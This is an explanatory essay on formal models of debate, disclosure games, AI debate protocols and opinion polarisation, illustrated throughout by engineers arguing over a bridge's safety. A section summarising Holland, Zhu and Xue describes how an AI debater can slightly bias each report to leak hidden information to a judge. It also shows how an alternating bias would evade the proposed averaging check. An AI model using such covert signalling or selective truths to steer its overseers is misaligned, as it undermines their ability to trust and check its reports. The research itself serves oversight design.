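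So fragmentation helps people who already think alike to agree, but it may not bring them any closer to people on another island, or to the truth. The true position lies on only one island, so until further arguments have eliminated the others, a growing consensus among like-minded debaters is weak evidence that they are right.

### Four ways of choosing an argument

People do not pick their arguments at random, and Betz also simulated debaters who follow a strategy. Handfield and colleagues describe the four that Betz studied, which differ in whose beliefs supply the premises:

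- *Fortify* argues from premises the speaker accepts to a conclusion the speaker accepts.
- *Attack* is a version of fortify in which the opponent rejects the conclusion.
- *Convert* argues from premises the opponent accepts to a conclusion the speaker accepts.
- *Undercut* is a version of convert in which the opponent rejects the conclusion.

The speaker accepts the conclusion in all four, so none of these arguments can refute the speaker's own position. They differ in how often they refute the opponent's position. An undercut always does, because the opponent accepts its premises and rejects its conclusion. An attack does so only if the opponent also happens to accept all the premises. With three sentences and two premises per argument, the two debaters must then already agree about everything except the conclusion. An engineer can therefore attack a thoroughgoing sceptic any number of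 times without changing the sceptic's mind, while an undercut like "not *p*, so *q*" changes it at once.

Whether an undercut brings the debaters closer together depends on how far apart they were. In the three-sentence debate, if they disagree about everything, the first undercut always makes them agree on one sentence, whichever opinion the opponent changes. If they disagree about only one sentence, it brings complete agreement one time in three and otherwise leaves them disagreeing about two. The speaker's conclusion in an undercut may be false, as long as one of the opponent's premises is false too.

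In Betz's simulations, a debater who ran out of arguments of the prescribed kind made random ones instead, so the set of coherent positions kept shrinking. Handfield and colleagues do not allow this substitution, so their debates can reach a stalemate with several positions still open. They found that collective accuracy, the average truthlikeness of the two debaters, stays much lower when both use strategies in the same family as fortify than when at least one keeps refuting a debater's position. The family that includes their closest equivalent to convert had mixed results. Kopecky simulated larger groups and found that beliefs polarised most when members kept fortifying their own.

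A debater who only ever fortifies is still rational by the model's rules, because all the arguments are valid and the debater gives up any position that somebody refutes. But an argument from a debater's own premises to their own conclusion mostly rules out positions similar to theirs, and the opponent's position may be very different.

### Debaters who dislike changing their minds

The debaters in Betz's simulations follow the strategy the programmer gives them. Handfield and colleagues instead asked which strategy a debater would choose. In their model, two debaters start from random positions, and at each turn one of them, picked at random, may argue. After each turn the debate continues with a fixed probability. If this probability is 0.8, a debate lasts four turns on average. For debates over three sentences, they calculated the expected outcomes exactly by tracking 2,816 possible states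 of the debate. Four sentences would have required about 2.5 million states, so for larger debates they ran at least 200,000 simulations of each pair of strategies.

Premises can be ones the speaker accepts, ones the opponent accepts, or ones that include something the speaker rejects or something the opponent rejects. The same four options apply to conclusions, and combining them gives sixteen strategies. The researchers sort these into four groups and add a seventeenth strategy, exit, which ends the debate before it starts.

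| Group | Number | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 2 | From premises the speaker accepts to a conclusion the speaker rejects | Every argument refutes one debater's position, unless that debater already holds the truth |
| Conservative | 6 | From premises the speaker accepts to a conclusion the speaker accepts | Never refutes the debater whose beliefs it draws on |
| Compromising | 6 | From premises the speaker accepts to a conclusion the opponent accepts | May refute a position, depending on where the two disagree |
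| Refusenik | 2, plus exit | From a premise the speaker rejects to a conclusion the opponent accepts | Never refutes either debater |

An engineer who uses the bold strategy in the table in effect argues against herself, looking for conflicts among her own beliefs. If her position is wrong anywhere, she can always find a valid argument that refutes it. Without errors, two debaters who do this reach more accurate beliefs than any other pair at almost every length of debate. A debater who uses the other bold strategy derives a conclusion the opponent rejects from premises the opponent accepts.

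Bold arguments also cause the most changes of mind, and the model's debaters dislike those. Each debater's payoff is

*u* = *w* · *v* − *d*,

where *v* is the number of true beliefs the debater holds at the end and *d* counts every change of opinion along the way. The weight *w* says how many changes of opinion one extra true belief is worth. Take a debate about three sentences with *w* = 4.5. Refusing to debate leaves a randomly placed debater with one and a half true beliefs on average, worth 6.75. A debater who argues, changes three opinions and ends up with two true beliefs gets 9 − 3 = 6, and would have done better to stay at home. One who changes four opinions and ends up with all three right gets 13.5 − 4 = 9.5.

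Both debaters have an interest in eliminating false positions, because each can then reach the truth with fewer changes of opinion. But each would rather the other be the one who has to change opinions along the way. Handfield and colleagues suggest that the best possible partner would eliminate every false position except the one you hold, and only then refute yours, so that you change position once and move directly to the truth.

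The researchers looked for equilibria between these debaters, meaning pairs of strategies where neither debater could do better by switching alone. At a continuation probability of 0.8, a low weight on truth (*w* = 2.5) produces a prisoner's dilemma. Both debaters would be better off if each used a compromising strategy, arguing from a premise they themselves reject to a conclusion the other rejects. But each does better by fortifying, whatever the other does, so both end up worse off. Weights of 3.5 and 4.5 produce a snowdrift game, named after two drivers stuck behind the same drift. Each would prefer that the other shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. In the corresponding equilibrium, one debater argues boldly against their own position, and the other uses a compromising strategy that puts fewer of their own opinions at risk. The pair ends up somewhat less accurate than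 if both had argued boldly. At a weight of 9.5, arguing boldly is both an equilibrium and the best outcome for the pair.

Mutual exit is an equilibrium at all these weights because once one debater has left, the other's choice makes no difference. When debaters care little about truth, it is also almost always the equilibrium with the most accurate beliefs, even though the debaters still disagree and their beliefs remain only as accurate as coin tosses.

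### Caring more about the truth can make things worse

Collective accuracy is higher when both debaters put a high weight on truth and are bold than when both put a low weight on it and exit. But Handfield and colleagues found that in a narrow band between these extremes, accuracy sometimes falls as that weight increases.

No pair of fixed strategies is stable in this band, because at least one debater always has a reason to switch, as in rock, paper, scissors. The only equilibria have the debaters choosing between strategies at random. A debater will randomise only between strategies that are equally attractive, and that depends on what the opponent does. So each debater's probabilities must make the other's strategies equally attractive.

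Penalty kicks in football work the same way. Suppose a club promises its goalkeeper a bonus for every save on the left. If the kicker carried on as before, the keeper would always dive left. The kicker therefore shoots left less often, until the keeper again has no reason to prefer either side. The keeper still dives left as often as before the bonus, because that frequency depends on what the kicker wants, so the keeper makes fewer of the saves that earn the bonus. Similarly, when debaters want true beliefs more, the balance holds only if their opponents more often use strategies that work against this.

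Where several equilibria existed, the researchers selected the most accurate one, so the result does not come from a pessimistic choice. They found the same dip when they selected the equilibrium with the highest payoffs. Still, the mechanism requires debaters to randomise in the right proportions, and few people argue like that. The finding is best read as a counterexample to the idea that better motives always produce better debates. The free-riding found at moderate weights is probably more relevant to actual discussions, since it requires only that people prefer that someone else do the rethinking.

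### What happens when people accept a bad argument

So far every argument has been valid. Handfield and colleagues relaxed this assumption with an error parameter, α, between 0 and 1. When a debater has both valid and invalid arguments to choose from, each invalid one carries α times the weight of a valid one in the random draw. When only invalid arguments are available, the debater uses one with probability α and otherwise passes. Whenever a debater uses an invalid argument, everyone accepts it, and it removes the true position.

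This loss is permanent in the model because Handfield and colleagues use classical logic, in which nothing said later can restore a position that an argument has eliminated. The debaters can still hold some true beliefs, but they can no longer hold every true belief at once, and further arguments may take them further from the truth. People in a real debate can recover by withdrawing an argument, which the model does not allow. If the engineers accept "*q*, so not *r*" alongside the three valid arguments about the bridge, no coherent position is left, and sensible people would conclude that one of the arguments must be wrong.

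Errors do the most harm to the strategy that otherwise does best. A debater who holds the true position and keeps looking for arguments against it can find only invalid ones. With α at 0.1, the debater has a one-in-ten chance of using one each turn, and about a 65% chance of abandoning the true position over ten turns. Bold debaters carry on until one position remains, while others often run out of suitable arguments and stop. Handfield and colleagues found that less argumentative strategies end up more accurate in long debates with errors, because debaters who have already reached the truth keep it when the debate stalls.

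As α rises, the debaters' choices also change. Each argument becomes a less reliable route to the truth but still requires just as many changes of mind, so more debaters prefer to leave. Leaving becomes the prevailing choice across large parts of the range that the researchers examined. Those who still debate, especially at length, rely more on conservative and compromising strategies. This gives some support to experts' familiar habit of sometimes declining to reopen a settled question with people who argue badly. However, the habit could equally protect a mistaken consensus, and the experts themselves would have no way to tell whether it was doing so.

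### Which assumptions survive when a judge decides

The optimistic result assumes that the arguments never rule out the truth, that everyone gives up a refuted position, and that the debate lasts long enough to eliminate nearly all false positions. It also helps if nobody forgets an argument. Kopecky's debaters meet all these standards of rationality but can still polarise before the debate ends.

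In a judged debate, only the judge can change position. Suppose the councillor judging the debate behaves exactly like a debater in the model, and both engineers may use only valid arguments. The engineer who wrongly argues that the bridge cannot carry the lorries can then never prove it, because the true position always remains coherent. If the councillor is right about all three sentences, neither engineer can change the councillor's position.

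A councillor who is right about the verdict but wrong about something else is easier to mislead. Suppose he believes the girders are sound and the bridge can carry the lorries, but thinks the council never strengthened it. The dishonest engineer opens with "*q* and *r*, so *p*". Although the argument is valid and its premises and conclusion are all true, the councillor now has to change one of his three opinions, and one time in three he will change his mind about the lorries. The honest engineer can win him back with further arguments if there is time, but the dishonest one can choose when to make such moves and wants the debate to end just after one succeeds. An advocate who chooses among true statements can mislead a judge even more directly when the judge has to rely on the advocates for the facts.

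Advocates in a judged debate also have different motives. Handfield and colleagues measured how far the two debaters' payoffs rise and fall together, and found a positive correlation wherever they could calculate one, so in those cases both debaters could gain from cooperating. A judged debate is zero-sum, which has advantages. An advocate with an assigned answer does not mind if the judge changes opinion, and has no reason to let the opponent do the refuting. If leaving means losing, the advocate has no reason to quit either.

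But the error parameter no longer describes the danger well. In the model, an invalid argument is usually an accident, and debaters draw it at random from the arguments that fit their strategy. A skilled, dishonest advocate searches for the invalid argument that this particular judge is most likely to accept, so even a judge who rarely accepts bad arguments may accept that one. The most persuasive answer, whose accuracy Kovařík and Carey use as their standard, may then not be the one with the best arguments.

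A judged debate allows a move that these simulations leave out. The honest advocate can show the judge where an argument is invalid before the judge draws further conclusions from it. If the councillor hears "*q*, so not *r*", the other engineer can reply that the load calculation already included the weight of the girders. Whether the honest side wins then depends on how easily it can find the flaw and how well the councillor can follow the explanation.

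## Choosing which true facts to disclose

Suppose both engineers have to tell the truth and the councillor can check every fact they show him. Each engineer still chooses which facts to show. Economists call such contests persuasion games and often use a seller as the example. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) imagines a furnace salesman whose chart shows the low lifetime cost of one model. The chart may be accurate, but the salesman chose what to put on it.

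### Ten facts and too few turns

Ten inspection reports cover ten parts of the bridge, and the council will admit lorries if most of the reports are favourable. Seven are favourable and three are not. Both engineers have read all ten, the councillor has read none, and the engineers take turns showing him one report at a time.

After three turns each, the councillor has seen three favourable reports and three unfavourable ones, a tie. On the fourth turn, the engineer who wants to admit lorries shows another favourable report, and her opponent has no unfavourable ones left. A councillor who only counts the reports shown now reaches the right verdict, by four to three. A councillor who also knows that there are ten reports, and that the opponent would have shown a fourth if he had one, can work out that the full count is seven to three.

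The tie breaks only when each side has more turns than the weaker side has reports, so debates take longest when the reports are almost evenly split. If each report is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable, three turns each reveal the majority in 11% of cases, four turns in 34% and five turns in 75%. In the other 25%, there is no majority because the two sides have the same number of reports.

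Letting speakers reopen the debate can also encourage disclosure. Hafer and Landa (2015), in *Optimal Institutions for Majoritarian Debate*, model debates before a majority vote among people who find different arguments convincing. They show that some rules always give speakers a reason to reveal everything before voting starts. The key condition is that speakers may restart the debate before every vote.

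The councillor could also hear only the engineer who favours lorries, ask her for six favourable reports, and rule against her if she cannot produce them. This always gives the right verdict, and when the reports split six to four, it takes fewer of them than a debate that continues until one side runs out. An opponent helps only if there is too little time for six reports, or if the councillor doesn't know how many to demand.

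### What a sceptical listener infers from silence

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) finds that when parties supply verifiable information, competition between them is sometimes unnecessary and sometimes not enough to bring out all the relevant facts. The paper examines the common assumption that opposed parties will bring out all these facts if they have enough time.

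To see why it may be unnecessary, suppose a single engineer has a test report that puts the bridge's capacity at 20, 30, 40 or 50 tonnes, and she wants the bridge to look as strong as possible. If the result is 50, she shows the report, so the councillor can infer from her silence that the capacity is at most 40. She should then also show a result of 40, because otherwise the councillor would suspect a lower one, and the same reasoning applies to 30. A result of 20 is the only one she gains nothing by showing, so if she stays silent, the councillor can infer that the result is 20.

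The councillor has to know that the report exists, that the engineer can prove any result it contains, and which way she wants him to decide. He also has to assume the worst when she says nothing. If he instead assumes an average result of 35 tonnes when she is silent, she will hide results of 20 and 30.

A councillor who is suspicious of silence can still be misled if he doesn't know whether the engineer has a test result. Suppose nobody has tested the bridge half of the time, and the engineer cannot prove when this is so. If all four capacities are equally likely, a councillor who reasons correctly will estimate about 32 tonnes when the engineer is silent. An engineer with a result of 40 or 50 will still show it, but one with a result of 20 can now keep quiet and leave the councillor with an estimate about 12 tonnes too high.

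Milgrom and Roberts reached four conclusions about when competition between informants helps:

- If the listener is strategically sophisticated, and well informed about the relevant variables and about what the parties want, competition may be unnecessary.
- If the listener is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not generally sufficient.
- If the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or the listener is trying to advance the parties' own welfare, competition can reduce or remove the need for sophistication and prior knowledge.
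- In other settings, good decisions require both competition and a sceptical listener.

According to the encyclopedia article *Paul Milgrom*, when the parties in a trial have opposed interests, even a naive judge who only chooses among the decisions they propose will decide correctly if three conditions hold. The parties must be equally well informed, both must have access to verifiable evidence that demonstrates the truth, and one of them must prefer the decision that the judge would make with full information. If the judge is about to make a mistake, one party then has both the motive and the evidence to prevent it.

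The condition about preferences can fail even when the parties are rivals. Suppose one building firm wants the council to repair the bridge and another wants the council to replace it, but the reports show that it needs no work. Neither firm has a reason to show those reports. A naive councillor will pay for one of the projects, while a sceptical one will ask for proof of a defect and, when neither firm provides any, pay for neither. Similarly, two AI debaters who choose their own answers may both choose wrong ones, whereas in a debate over a yes-or-no question, one side always has a reason to defend the truth.

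Wariness and competition can also substitute for each other in markets. *Persuasion Through Selective Disclosure* models sellers who use personal information to decide what to show each customer, and finds that sellers and customers can both benefit. Laws that require the customer's consent help customers only when competition is weak or uneven, customers are unwary, and sellers can charge different people different prices.

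### Paying people to find the evidence

The engineers can disclose only facts that somebody has gathered, and gathering them takes work. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why an organisation might pay two people to search for evidence on opposite sides instead of one neutral investigator to search on both. The paper assumes that the organisation cannot observe how hard people search and can reward them only according to its final decision.

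Suppose the council will keep the present weight limit unless somebody gives a reason to raise or lower it. Searching for a reason to raise the limit costs £1,200 of an engineer's time and has a 40% chance of success, as does searching for a reason to lower it. If both searches succeed, the reasons cancel out and the limit stays.

An advocate for raising the limit wins if her search succeeds and her opponent's fails, which happens 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the time. A £5,000 bonus for winning is worth £1,200 to her on average, which just covers the cost of searching. The council can therefore get both searches done for an average of £2,400.

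Now suppose the council promises one neutral investigator a bonus whenever the limit changes in either direction. If he searches on one side only, it changes 40% of the time. If he searches on both sides, it changes 48% of the time, because his second search often cancels out his first. The second search costs him £1,200 and raises his chance of a bonus by only eight percentage points, so the bonus has to be £15,000 before he will search on both sides, and the council pays £7,200 on average. If each search succeeds at least half the time, no bonus is large enough, because a second search no longer makes a change more likely.

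The neutral investigator would also be tempted to hide one of two conflicting findings to collect the bonus. Advocates have the same temptation, but each has an opponent looking for what they would hide. The argument for advocates is weaker if the council can pay for evidence directly, whichever side it supports, or if investigators care about doing the job properly. In *Decision Rules and Optimal Delegation of Information Acquisition*, Palumbo (2000) adds that the best arrangement depends on how much discretion the decision-maker has. Wide discretion allows more flexibility but requires the parties directly concerned to gather the information.

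### When a reply works as an admission

In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) asked how a listener should interpret a debate that is too short to reveal all the facts. In their model, each of five aspects supports one side or the other with equal probability, which gives 32 possible states. The side supported by at least three aspects should win. Both debaters know the state. They can disclose only aspects that actually support their own side, and the listener has time to hear only two in total.

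In the bridge example, the five aspects could be the condition of the deck, girders, bearings, piers and foundations, from top to bottom. One engineer argues that the bridge is sound, and the other argues that it is not. The bridge counts as sound if at least three of the five parts are sound. Glazer and Rubinstein looked for the rules that lead to the wrong verdict in the fewest states.

| Procedure | Rule for deciding | Mistakes in 32 states |
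|---|---|---|
| No debate | Always give the same verdict | 16 |
| One engineer shows two sound parts | Any two will do | 10 |
| One engineer shows two sound parts | Both from the top three, or both from the bottom two | 4 |
| Each shows one part, at the same time | Best possible rule | 5 |
| Each shows one part, in turn | Best possible rule | 3 |
| Each shows one part, in turn | The reply must concern an adjacent part | 5 |
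| Each shows one part, in turn | The reply must come from the same group (top three or bottom two) | 7 |

The best rule for one speaker works because, with only two groups, any three sound parts must include at least two from the same group. An engineer with a good case can therefore always meet the demand. She wins wrongly only in the four states where exactly two parts are sound and both are in the same group.

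When the engineers take turns, counting is useless, because in 30 of the 32 states each of them shows one part. A listener who broke these ties by flipping a coin would be wrong in 15 states on average. The best rule makes only three mistakes because it considers what the second speaker did not say.

Suppose the first engineer shows that the deck is sound. Under one of the best rules, her opponent can win only by showing that the girders are defective. If he points to defective bearings instead, the councillor infers that the girders are sound, because he would have pointed to them if they were defective. Two parts are then sound, one is defective and two are unknown, so the probability that most parts are sound is 75%. If the opponent shows that the girders are defective, that probability is only 20%, once the councillor takes into account that the first engineer would have opened with something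 unanswerable if she could. Evidence about the girders and evidence about the bearings carry the same weight on their own, but they lead to opposite verdicts as replies to the deck.

The best rules therefore violate what Glazer and Rubinstein call the debate consistency principle, the intuitive requirement that if bearings lose as a reply to the deck, the deck should win as a reply to bearings. Under the rule above, neither defeats the other, so the first speaker wins both debates. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule contains such a pair of arguments. They also describe a related model by Fishman and Hagerty, in which a speaker may present one of several equally informative signals. The best rule there puts the signals in a fixed order, and a speaker who presents the fifth, for example, is taken to admit that the first four were unfavourable.

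People seem to find a reply more persuasive when its example is close to the opponent's. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine arguing that education had improved in most capital cities, against an opponent who had just shown that it had got worse in Bangkok. Of 38 students, 50% chose Manila as the strongest reply, while Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels each got at most 21%. When the opponent's example was Amsterdam, 78% of another 62 students chose Brussels. In a dispute about television channels, 69% of 58 students preferred to answer evidence about Tuesday with evidence about Wednesday instead of Thursday. *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, also by Glazer and Rubinstein, reports that about 66% of students preferred to answer praise of one musician in a band by criticising the musician standing next to him. These surveys were small,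 and they do not show that listeners who judge replies this way make better decisions.

The theory itself gives some reason for doubt, because the best rule is hard to put into words. For instance, a reply to the bearings must concern the piers, but a reply to the piers must concern the girders or the foundations. Rules that people could state do worse, and the table shows that the listener then makes fewer mistakes after hearing two facts from a single speaker than after hearing one fact from each of two debaters. Everyone must also expect the same rule. In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, the listener has no reason to abandon the best rule after hearing the arguments, but another stable pattern looks more natural and produces seven mistakes. In that pattern, the first debater raises the first aspect in her favour, and her opponent raises the next one in his.

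A small change to the procedure works much better than any of these rules. The first engineer names three parts and claims, without proof, that they are sound. Her opponent wins if and only if he shows that one of them is defective. The outcome is always correct, and the councillor never has to check more than one part. This works because the first engineer makes a claim that could be false, and if it is, her opponent knows which part the councillor should check.

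### Debaters who reveal features of the world

As in these economic models, debaters in Kovařík and Carey's model of AI debate only disclose facts. The world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the question asks for a quantity that depends on some of them. Two debaters who know every feature each give an answer, then take turns revealing *N* features each. The judge uses these to update an initial belief and reach an estimate. Each debater's payoff is the distance from that estimate to the opponent's answer, minus the distance to their own. Kovařík and Carey leave out lies because an opponent could point to a false claim, and the judge could check that feature and penalise the liar.

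If the answer depends on no more than *N* features, telling the truth is the best strategy. Either debater alone can reveal all the relevant features, so neither can keep the judge from the right answer. With *N* + 1 relevant features, this is no longer guaranteed. The error can be as large as 1, the maximum, and for some questions it averages ½.

The judge in this model knows how likely each state of the world is and calculates perfectly, but treats the revealed features as if they had turned up by chance. Because the judge infers nothing from the debaters' choice of what to reveal, it is not a sceptic in Milgrom and Roberts's sense. In the example of the ten reports, suppose the odds that the bridge is safe start out even, each favourable report doubles them and each unfavourable one halves them. All ten reports together give odds of 16 to 1, or a 94% probability that the bridge is safe.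 But after three turns each, the judge's estimate is still 50%. Both debaters know this in advance, so both do best by answering 50%, even though they know the right answer is 94%. A fourth turn raises the judge's estimate to 67%.

When each fact is independent evidence, as in this debate, debaters do best by using their strongest facts. If they also show the strongest ones first, the judge can work out how wrong the estimate might be. After three turns each, four reports remain, and none can be stronger than the weakest one shown so far. The true odds must therefore lie between 1 to 16 and 16 to 1, a probability between 6% and 94%. A cautious judge would know that the debate had settled very little.

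The judge can do better when most features hardly matter. Kovařík and Carey analyse a case in which the first feature accounts for at most half of the possible variation in the answer, the second for a quarter, and so on. Each argument reveals one binary digit of one feature. If the possible answers differ by at most *L*, the error after *N* rounds is at most *L*/2^*k*, where *k* is √*N* rounded down. For *L* = 1, the error is at most 1/8 after nine rounds and 1/32 after 25.

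### Questions that defeat a truthful debate

Kovařík and Carey also constructed questions on which debate does badly although nobody lies. Some of these are unfair to one side. For example, if the bridge is safe only when all twenty of its parts are sound, the honest engineer has to show that every part is sound, while her opponent only has to avoid helping her. With ten turns each, she runs out of turns before she can finish. If the judge initially expected most parts to be defective, he will still be almost certain that the bridge is unsafe.

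This would not fool a sceptical judge. The opponent could have won by showing a single defective part, so his failure to show one suggests that there are none. A judge who ignores that failure could still be fooled, but organisers could prevent this by requiring the side that alleges a defect to produce one.

Scepticism helps less when each new fact can reverse the answer. For example, a long calculation ends with the right sign if it contains an even number of sign errors. If each line is as likely to contain an error as not, a judge who has seen all but one of the lines still gives the result a 50% chance of having the right sign, because the last line could reverse it. A judge who expects errors to be rare assumes after each one that no more will follow. If the calculation is full of errors and this judge sees them one by one, the judge alternates between being almost sure the sign is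 right and almost sure it is wrong, and ends up agreeing with whoever spoke last.

A debater can also use true facts to waste time. The dishonest engineer points out a crack in a girder, which is rare and alarming. The honest engineer must then use a turn to show that workers have bolted a steel plate over it, a repair as rare as the crack. If the bridge has ten cracks repaired this way, the dishonest engineer can repeat this for ten rounds, and the judge may run out of patience before hearing about anything else. The delay is longer if explaining away one crack takes several facts.

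Organisers can sometimes detect these failures without knowing the right answer by running the same debate with the speaking order reversed. In this model, the last speaker never does worse than the first. If the judge's final estimate is 0.3 when one side speaks last and 0.7 when the other does, at least one estimate must be off by at least 0.2, half the gap between them. Matching estimates don't rule out an error, though. With the ten reports, the order makes no difference, but the judge is 44 percentage points from the truth after three turns.

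Real debaters can reveal single facts, but they can also make broad claims that an opponent can challenge. Kovařík and Carey consider a dispute about whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, where the judge can inspect only one pixel. One debater says that a brown patch is the dog's ear, and the other says it is the collar of a white cat. They continue until they disagree about the colour of one pixel, which the judge then checks. The debaters' broad claims serve the same purpose here as the list of three sound parts in Glazer and Rubinstein's error-free procedure. Kovařík and Carey expect such claims to be critical to the success of debate, but their model leaves them out.

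### Winning honestly while conveying something else

Glazer and Rubinstein's listener learns from a debater's choice of facts as well as from the facts themselves. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can also use this choice for purposes unrelated to the verdict. In their example, a debater has to establish that a bridge is unsafe, and also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. If any one of several defects would prove the bridge unsafe, the debater can pick those that look like neglect. The verdict is correct and every statement is true, but the judge also forms a view about what caused the damage, which was not the question under debate.

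To measure this effect, they use a protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. One debater goes through a long computation and reports, at each step, the probability that the next binary digit will be 1. The other debater may challenge a report, and the judge then checks only that step. The debaters estimate these probabilities from samples, so the protocol has to tolerate small errors. A debater who knows a hidden yes-or-no fact can therefore raise every report by a small amount Δ if the answer is yes and lower every report by Δ if it is no.

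This is like tossing a slightly weighted coin, where one toss reveals almost nothing about which way it leans but thousands may reveal it clearly. Holland and colleagues prove that the information available to the judge grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of rounds, until it reaches the limit set by the initial uncertainty about the hidden fact. Doubling the bias therefore has the same effect as quadrupling the length of the debate.

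Larger biases also make it more likely that an honest opponent will notice and win. But the debater's chance of winning hardly changes as long as Δ stays below 1/(16*d*), where *d* is at least 150 and grows with the computation's sensitivity to small errors. Below that limit, the chance of winning stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the probability that the computation itself outputs 1. With *d* = 150, the limit is about 0.0004, and at that limit Δ² times the number of rounds reaches 1 only after nearly six million rounds. No human debate lasts that long, but a round here covers only one digit of a computation. The measure also counts information that an observer could in principle work out from the record, even if the judge notices nothing, so the result shows that information can leak but not that the debater can change the judge's beliefs.

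As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge the average error over the last *W* rounds as well as the error in a single report. Averaging tends to cancel random errors but leaves a constant bias in place. For a true claim, a debater who reports without bias then wins with probability at least 3/5, and one whose bias is 1/(*d*√*W*) or more wins with probability at most 1/150. The window must span 256 rounds for this guarantee to cover a bias of 1/(16*d*).

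Catching smaller biases takes longer windows, and the judge has to examine more steps to settle each challenge, so the debate saves less effort. A debater could also avoid a constant bias by raising the odd-numbered reports and lowering the even-numbered ones to signal "yes", and doing the reverse for "no". This would leave the average almost unchanged while conveying about as much information. Holland and colleagues claim only that the check limits the strategy they studied, not that it keeps the record free of hidden information.

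## Groups that exchange reasons with limited memory or biased uptake

People in a large group can end up with one-sided evidence even when no advocate is deliberately selecting it, because of whom they talk to, what they forget, or which reasons they think worth repeating. Several computer models simulate such groups, and most measure polarisation, in which opinions form clusters that become more alike inside and move further apart from each other. Kopecky (2023), in *Argumentation-induced rational issue polarisation*, distinguishes this from hostility between groups, which can grow even if their opinions do not diverge.

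A polarised group can also be closer to the truth than a group that agrees. If a bridge is safe, a town divided about its safety is on average closer to the truth than one that unanimously believes it unsafe. *Ill-informed Consensus or Truthful Disagreement?* (Stein, Romeijn and Mäs, 2025) likewise finds that groups with limited information can reach a consensus where full information would have left them in fundamental disagreement. Most of these models cannot measure error because they do not specify what is true.

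### Talking mainly to the like-minded

In 2013, the sociologists Michael Mäs and Andreas Flache showed that a model can explain polarisation without assuming, as some models do, that people move away from the views of those who differ from them. In their model, every reason counts either for or against a proposal, and all reasons have equal weight. Each agent, or simulated person, keeps six reasons in mind, and its opinion is their average, with reasons in favour counted as +1 and reasons against as −1. To take in a new reason, the agent drops the one it has held longest. Agents with similar opinions are more likely to talk to each other.

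Suppose two residents each remember four reasons for reopening the bridge and two against, so both have an opinion of (4 − 2)/6, or 1/3. One tells the other a reason in favour that she had not heard, and she happens to forget one of her reasons against to make room for it. She now has five reasons in favour and one against, so her opinion rises to 2/3. If the residents had averaged their opinions instead, both would have stayed at 1/3.

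People who favour reopening can therefore make each other more certain by trading favourable reasons, since they rarely meet opponents who would remind them of the forgotten objections. Opponents of reopening can become more certain in the same way. Mäs and Flache also ran a group-discussion experiment with 96 participants, which supported the idea that exchanging arguments can split a group even when nobody is pushed away by an opponent's views.

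Kopecky (2022), in *Arguments as Drivers of Issue Polarisation in Debates Among Artificial Agents*, notes that agents in the model polarise only if they prefer similar partners. The model doesn't specify whether reopening the bridge would be a good idea, so the two camps could be equally mistaken, or one could be entirely right.

### Forgetting the reasons that fit least well

Daniel Singer and colleagues (2019) asked whether groups could polarise even if everybody heard everybody else and behaved reasonably. In their model, as Kopecky describes it, 500 reasons bear on one proposition, each with a strength and a direction. An agent's opinion is the sum of the reasons it remembers, and in the main experiment it remembers only seven. Agents get new reasons from the world or from other agents, who share them publicly and without bias. For each reason it takes in, an agent has to forget another,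 and "coherence-minded" agents forget the one that least supports their current opinion.

A smaller example shows why this causes trouble. Suppose there are six reasons about whether the bridge is safe, with strengths +3, +2, +1, −1, −2 and −3, and two engineers can each remember three. Anna remembers +3, +1 and −2, which add up to +2. Ben remembers −3, −1 and +2, which add up to −2. Each then tells the other the one reason they remember against their own view. Anna receives +2 and forgets −2, and Ben receives −2 and forgets +2. Anna's total is now +6 and Ben's is −6, although the six reasons add up to zero. If Ben now tells Anna his strongest reason, −3, her total is still positive, so she forgets that reason too.

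Both engineers consider every reason they hear, but they can't remember them all, so each keeps the ones that fit together best. With unlimited memory, both would eventually have all six reasons and agree on a total of zero. In the simulations, too, polarisation weakened as memory grew, and disappeared when agents remembered everything.

Kopecky doubts that agents with so little memory can show that rational people polarise. He argues that nobody could meaningfully discuss a conference talk with only seven reasons in mind. The finding that people can retain about seven items concerns short-term memory, such as remembering a telephone number for a few seconds, and people remember what they learned in their training for decades. Rational people who noticed that they were forgetting evidence would also take notes, as the jurors do in the play *Twelve Angry Men*. These objections weaken the claim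 about rationality more than the model's description of ordinary residents, who may follow a dispute for months without writing anything down.

The total of all the reasons is a rough benchmark, since it is the opinion of someone who forgets nothing. Anna and Ben both end up further from it than they started, so in this example polarisation and error go together. But the benchmark only reflects what the available reasons support, and a bridge can be safe even when most reports about it are unfavourable.

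### Polarisation without forgetting

Kopecky's own models use Betz's framework but remove the memory limit and the preference for similar partners, so every agent hears and remembers every argument. In the main experiment of the 2022 study, 50 agents with random opinions debated 20 sentences. The agents in a debate either all used the same one of four strategies or picked one at random each time, and Kopecky ran 1,000 debates for each of these five options. A debate ended at an inferential density of 0.8, after about 90 to 130 arguments on average.

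A clustering algorithm then sorted the agents into groups with similar opinions. Kopecky measured how much more agents disagreed with members of other groups than with members of their own. This group divergence is 1 when there are two groups whose members agree with each other about everything and disagree with the other group about everything.

| Strategy | Whose beliefs supply the premises | Mean divergence, 50 agents and 20 sentences | Mean divergence, 20 agents and 10 sentences |
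|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | The speaker's | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Fortify | The speaker's | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Random mixture | Varies | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Undercut | The opponent's | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Convert | The opponent's | 0.29 | 0.30 |

Divergence tended to rise under every strategy, but it rose more when speakers argued from their own beliefs. The averages don't fully show this difference. In the main experiment, 16% of debates using the convert strategy ended with a divergence below 0.2, compared with 0.8% of those using attack. Whose premises speakers used mattered more than whether they criticised their opponents. An undercut directly exposes a conflict in the opponent's beliefs, yet it polarised groups much less than fortifying did.

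The contrast was greatest when Kopecky started the debate with two camps of 25 that disagreed about every sentence. With the attack and fortify strategies, neither camp changed its opinions, because each rejected all the premises that the other argued from. With convert and undercut, an argument refuted everyone in the opposing camp at once, and the camp began to break up because its members did not all change the same opinion.

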